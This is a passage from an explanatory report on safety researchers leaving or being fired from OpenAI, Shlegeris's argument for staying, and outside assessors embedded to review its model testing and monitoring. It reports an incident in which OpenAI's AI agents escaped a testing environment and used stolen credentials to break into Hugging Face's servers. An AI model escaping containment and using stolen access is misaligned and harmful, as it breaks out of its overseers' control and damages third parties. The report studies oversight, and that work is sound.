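Some reports of the testimony get Campbell's career and the history of the safety teams wrong. TechCrunch reports that she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021, when she was still working on the API. Business Insider writes that OpenAI already had two long-term safety teams when she arrived, but OpenAI did not announce Superalignment until 2023. Piedmont Exedra misdates the end of Superalignment, which makes the closure of both teams look like a single event that drove her out. In fact, she stayed for about six months after OpenAI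 closed Superalignment and left after it closed her own team, which fits the reason she gave.

### The April 2025 court brief

Ngo and Campbell publicly opposed OpenAI's plans before the trial. On 11 April 2025, they and ten other former employees asked the judge in Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, which offers the court information or arguments from people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them. The twelve included Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, another safety researcher, but not Brundage (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

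The group opposed a restructuring in which OpenAI's nonprofit would lose control of the business. They argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. They also thought it would betray employees and donors who had supported OpenAI because of its commitments. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their own decisions to join.

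They warned that without nonprofit control the company would be more likely to cut corners on safety, as All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* reports. They also worried that OpenAI might break its charter's promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Keeping this promise could cost investors a lot of money, so a company that answered mainly to investors would have a strong reason to break it.

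One signatory, Todor Markov, used the harshest language, in a separate declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit contracts. Markov had come to see OpenAI's charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reason for caution, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Ngo had a similar distrust of the leadership, but Markov's declaration was his alone and did not represent Ngo or Campbell.

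OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its existing for-profit arm was becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief because, she wrote, it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. She did not rule on whether the brief was right.

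The brief is good evidence of what Ngo and Campbell believed in April 2025, but weaker evidence of why they resigned the previous autumn, when OpenAI's board was still considering the restructuring.

### Weng and Adler

Lilian Weng also resigned that autumn, days before Ngo. She wrote that she was ready for something new after almost seven years at OpenAI, and did not criticise the company. Although she was senior in research and safety, her note gives no reason to count her among those who left over safety.

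Adler left in mid-November 2024. In a public statement in late January 2025, he wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him, that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that racing made it less likely anyone would find one in time. He was criticizing the whole industry. He focused more on OpenAI that April, when he signed both the court brief and an open letter against the restructuring, as Fortune reported.

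### How the three sets of reasons differ

Brundage wanted time, independence and freedom to publish, and thought he had already given OpenAI much of the advice he had to offer. Ngo doubted he could reliably do good from inside the company and did not trust its leadership. Campbell had lost the team and the manager who made her work possible, and saw nowhere else at OpenAI to continue it.

Different changes at OpenAI might therefore have kept each of them. More trustworthy leaders would have addressed one of Ngo's concerns, though he might still have found it too hard to tell which work was robustly positive. Campbell might well have stayed if OpenAI had kept the AGI Readiness team. Brundage would have been harder to keep, because he could not have judged the AI industry independently while working for a company in it, even one with excellent leaders and a generous publication policy.

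## The case for staying, and what has happened since

Brundage encouraged others to work at OpenAI even as he left. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a fuller case for staying in an online post in January 2025. Ngo wrote his comment about untrustworthy leaders under that post.

### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris described a situation he found frighteningly plausible, in which a company is rushing to build powerful AI. The company sometimes talks about risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own systems might work against it, though ten of its employees do. Like many startups, it lets employees act without much permission, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little influence, and they can continue only as long as firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone. Shlegeris thought they could still collect evidence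 of danger, introduce some protections that take little effort, and research how to make models trustworthy.

His argument depends on how few such people there are. If one of the ten leaves, the company loses a tenth of the people trying to make it safer, and the replacement may not care about the problem. One departure would matter much less at a company with hundreds of such employees. For this reason, Shlegeris did not apply the argument to Anthropic, where he thought many people would already try to use sensible safety techniques. He usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depended on their skills. His argument therefore gives people the strongest reason to stay at the most careless companies, which are also the hardest places for them to work.

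Some commenters thought he was far too optimistic about what ten employees could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful change makes somebody else's work harder. Software at a large company often only just works, and the engineers who built it have moved on to other things and have little reason to accept a change that might break it. Even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most. The critic conceded that one measure, checking records of how staff had used AI, would probably be a manageable burden.

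They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris had assumed that the ten would get about 3% of the company's supply. A supporter defended this figure by arguing that ten people out of roughly a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount and could ask for more when a project had obvious benefits for the company. The critic also started from 1% but reduced it to perhaps 0.3%, because a careless company would value their work less than other research. Another commenter pointed out that the Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. This objection matters less than the one about burdening colleagues, because the critic thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%, while more computing power would not help the ten if other teams refused to adopt what they built.

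A careless company may also stop its staff from publishing evidence of risk. Outsiders can publish it, but the company may be more sceptical of their research.

The argument applies best to technical staff, because they can change how a company builds and monitors its models. Brundage had made a similar distinction when he wrote that policy research benefits from independence more often than safety and security work does. Shlegeris's argument is therefore a weaker objection to the resignations of Brundage, Ngo and Campbell than it would be to the departure of three engineers with access to the models.

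### Were the departures protests?

In the same discussion, one commenter thought that only one or two safety staff had ever quit a leading lab to protest its policies, and that none of those had considered staying a real option. The commenter thought the rest had left because they expected to be more effective elsewhere. Another replied that about six people had called OpenAI reckless, more or less explicitly, when they announced they were leaving. The second commenter counted Brundage and Ngo among those who had left with a big public message.

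The two commenters were partly arguing about different things, since a person may leave for a better research job and also use the announcement to criticise the old employer. The second commenter accepted that it was hard to say people had quit to protest, but thought they had clearly used their exits to protest. For Brundage, the evidence was mostly what he wrote after leaving, which the commenter called harsh. Ngo himself cited distrust of the leadership, which doesn't quite fit either commenter's description.

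Shlegeris had spoken to many people who left AI companies they considered not cautious enough. He would not usually have called them protesters, since most had not directly criticised the company after leaving. In his experience, most had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. If he is right, public resignations give a misleading picture of the whole group, because people who leave quietly are much harder to count.

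### Achiam and the Mission Alignment team

Joshua Achiam, who was to take over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects, stayed. On 25 September 2024 Altman had announced him as head of the Mission Alignment team, whose purpose was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Less than a year and a half later, in early 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that he described the new job as serving the same mission. It is unclear what became of the AGI Readiness projects.

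In July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, 吕 (2026) reports that Achiam gave no specific cause and said he had considered the decision for a long time. Achiam wrote that he could pursue the mission outside a frontier lab because the whole world now knew the "secret" of AI's potential. He remained hopeful about a peaceful and prosperous future.

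吕 presents the departure as part of a growing split between safety and commerce, and writes that Achiam's move to chief futurist took away his power to review products before launch. The article gives no source for that claim, and a job promoting a company's mission does not normally include a veto over its products. Achiam did not blame commercial pressure, and his reasons resemble Brundage's more than Ngo's.

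Days later Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. Gizmodo compared his post to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but acknowledged there was no direct evidence that a safety dispute was behind his exit. Wired reported that Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, would take over Heidecke's teams, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems.

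Research chief Mark Chen's explanation to Wired may matter more than the departures. He said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in much shorter cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. Chen was defending the company, but three months later a member of its safety team gave the same pressure as his reason for quitting.

### Robinson's resignation

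David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic at the start of October 2026 explaining why he had left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier releases.

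Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, he wrote that this approach guarantees occasional failures and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

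He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he believed necessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Hiring more safety staff would not fully address his criticism, because he objected to the pace and culture of the whole company.

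爱范儿 quoted online readers who were less impressed and wanted anyone resigning from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold. Having money makes it easier to resign, but Robinson could still be right about safety procedures he had helped to write.

A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for the last claim. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, which suggests that OpenAI was not ignoring its safety staff entirely.

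Robinson had spent three and a half years doing roughly what Shlegeris recommends, and he left behind a framework that OpenAI still used. He achieved something real by staying, even though he concluded that the company's culture prevented such work from being enough.

### The firing of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 2 October, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, as Bot Mutiny noted, and the timing alone does not establish one.

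On 8 October the three posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next day that a thorough investigation had "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the information.

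The researchers disputed OpenAI's account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

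Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information while trying to make AI safer, and a company might enforce the rule more strictly against someone who causes it trouble. Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. According to 爱范儿, he wrote that the kind of information they had supposedly mishandled mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had not explained enough to justify such a serious step.

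Without those details, employees cannot tell where the limit is. The three warned that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Brundage had told colleagues in 2024 that people almost always overestimate the consequences of speaking up. The firings make his advice harder to follow for anyone whose work involves talking to outsiders, though they do not disprove his claim, since OpenAI may be right about the policy violation.

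### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The dismissed researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit third-party safety monitors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from the four organisations would work on OpenAI's premises and examine how it tests and monitors its models.

The letter does not deserve credit for this, because Altman had already promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, before the firings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Pressure from a public failure and from a competitor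 therefore explains more than any one resignation does. But people inside OpenAI still had to negotiate the agreements and decide which systems to open, and Shlegeris wanted safety-minded employees to be there for that kind of work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

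- **Access:** Transluce can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the reasoning that models write out before answering. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
- **Money and staff:** OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It must approve the people Transluce sends.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.
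- **Disputes:** Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing about internal-only models is a serious limit, because an AI company can take risks with a system long before releasing it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during testing. The committee will learn what Transluce finds about such models, but the public will not. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how its restrictions affected the conclusions, so readers should know roughly what is missing.

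Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine the people overseeing them, has a longer arrangement. Six of its staff will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

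Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what an assessor has failed to ask about. OpenAI answered that assessors could request conversations with other staff, that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. After the October firings, employees on an approved list may at least know that they can speak to an assessor safely, though the list doesn't protect anyone who is not on it.

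Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge, but welcomed the programme because the partners were credible and the company had admitted them voluntarily. Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the assessors will change anything OpenAI does.

### AVERI and Brundage's later criticism

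Brundage has criticised OpenAI more sharply since leaving. In March 2025 he objected to a company document that treated the cautious release of GPT-2, which he had worked on, as the product of an outdated view of AI risk. He replied that OpenAI had released the model in stages and learned from each one, which was consistent with the approach it now claimed to follow. He also worried that the document put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting. If he had stayed, he could have made the same argument internally, but the public would not have heard it from someone involved in the release.

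His main project is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants third-party audits of AI companies to work much like financial audits. Kahn's report on its launch described a proposed four-level scale of assurance. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that companies already arranged, and the highest would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. A common scale would make it harder for a company to call a brief test of a finished product an audit.

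Like Transluce, AVERI does not depend on OpenAI to pay its staff. Both organisations still need the companies' cooperation to see anything confidential, which is why Brundage wants more than voluntary arrangements.

The November pilots resemble what AVERI had been asking for, but OpenAI did not choose AVERI as an assessor, and the known pressures behind Altman's pledge came from elsewhere. AVERI may have helped make the idea of deep outside access familiar, but such influence is hard to detect, and the fact that AVERI asked first is not evidence of it.

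The same caution applies to legislation. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law passed six months after AVERI's launch and requires something close to AVERI's main proposal. Crediting AVERI with the law would require evidence, such as a lawmaker citing its work or a draft that adopted its wording.
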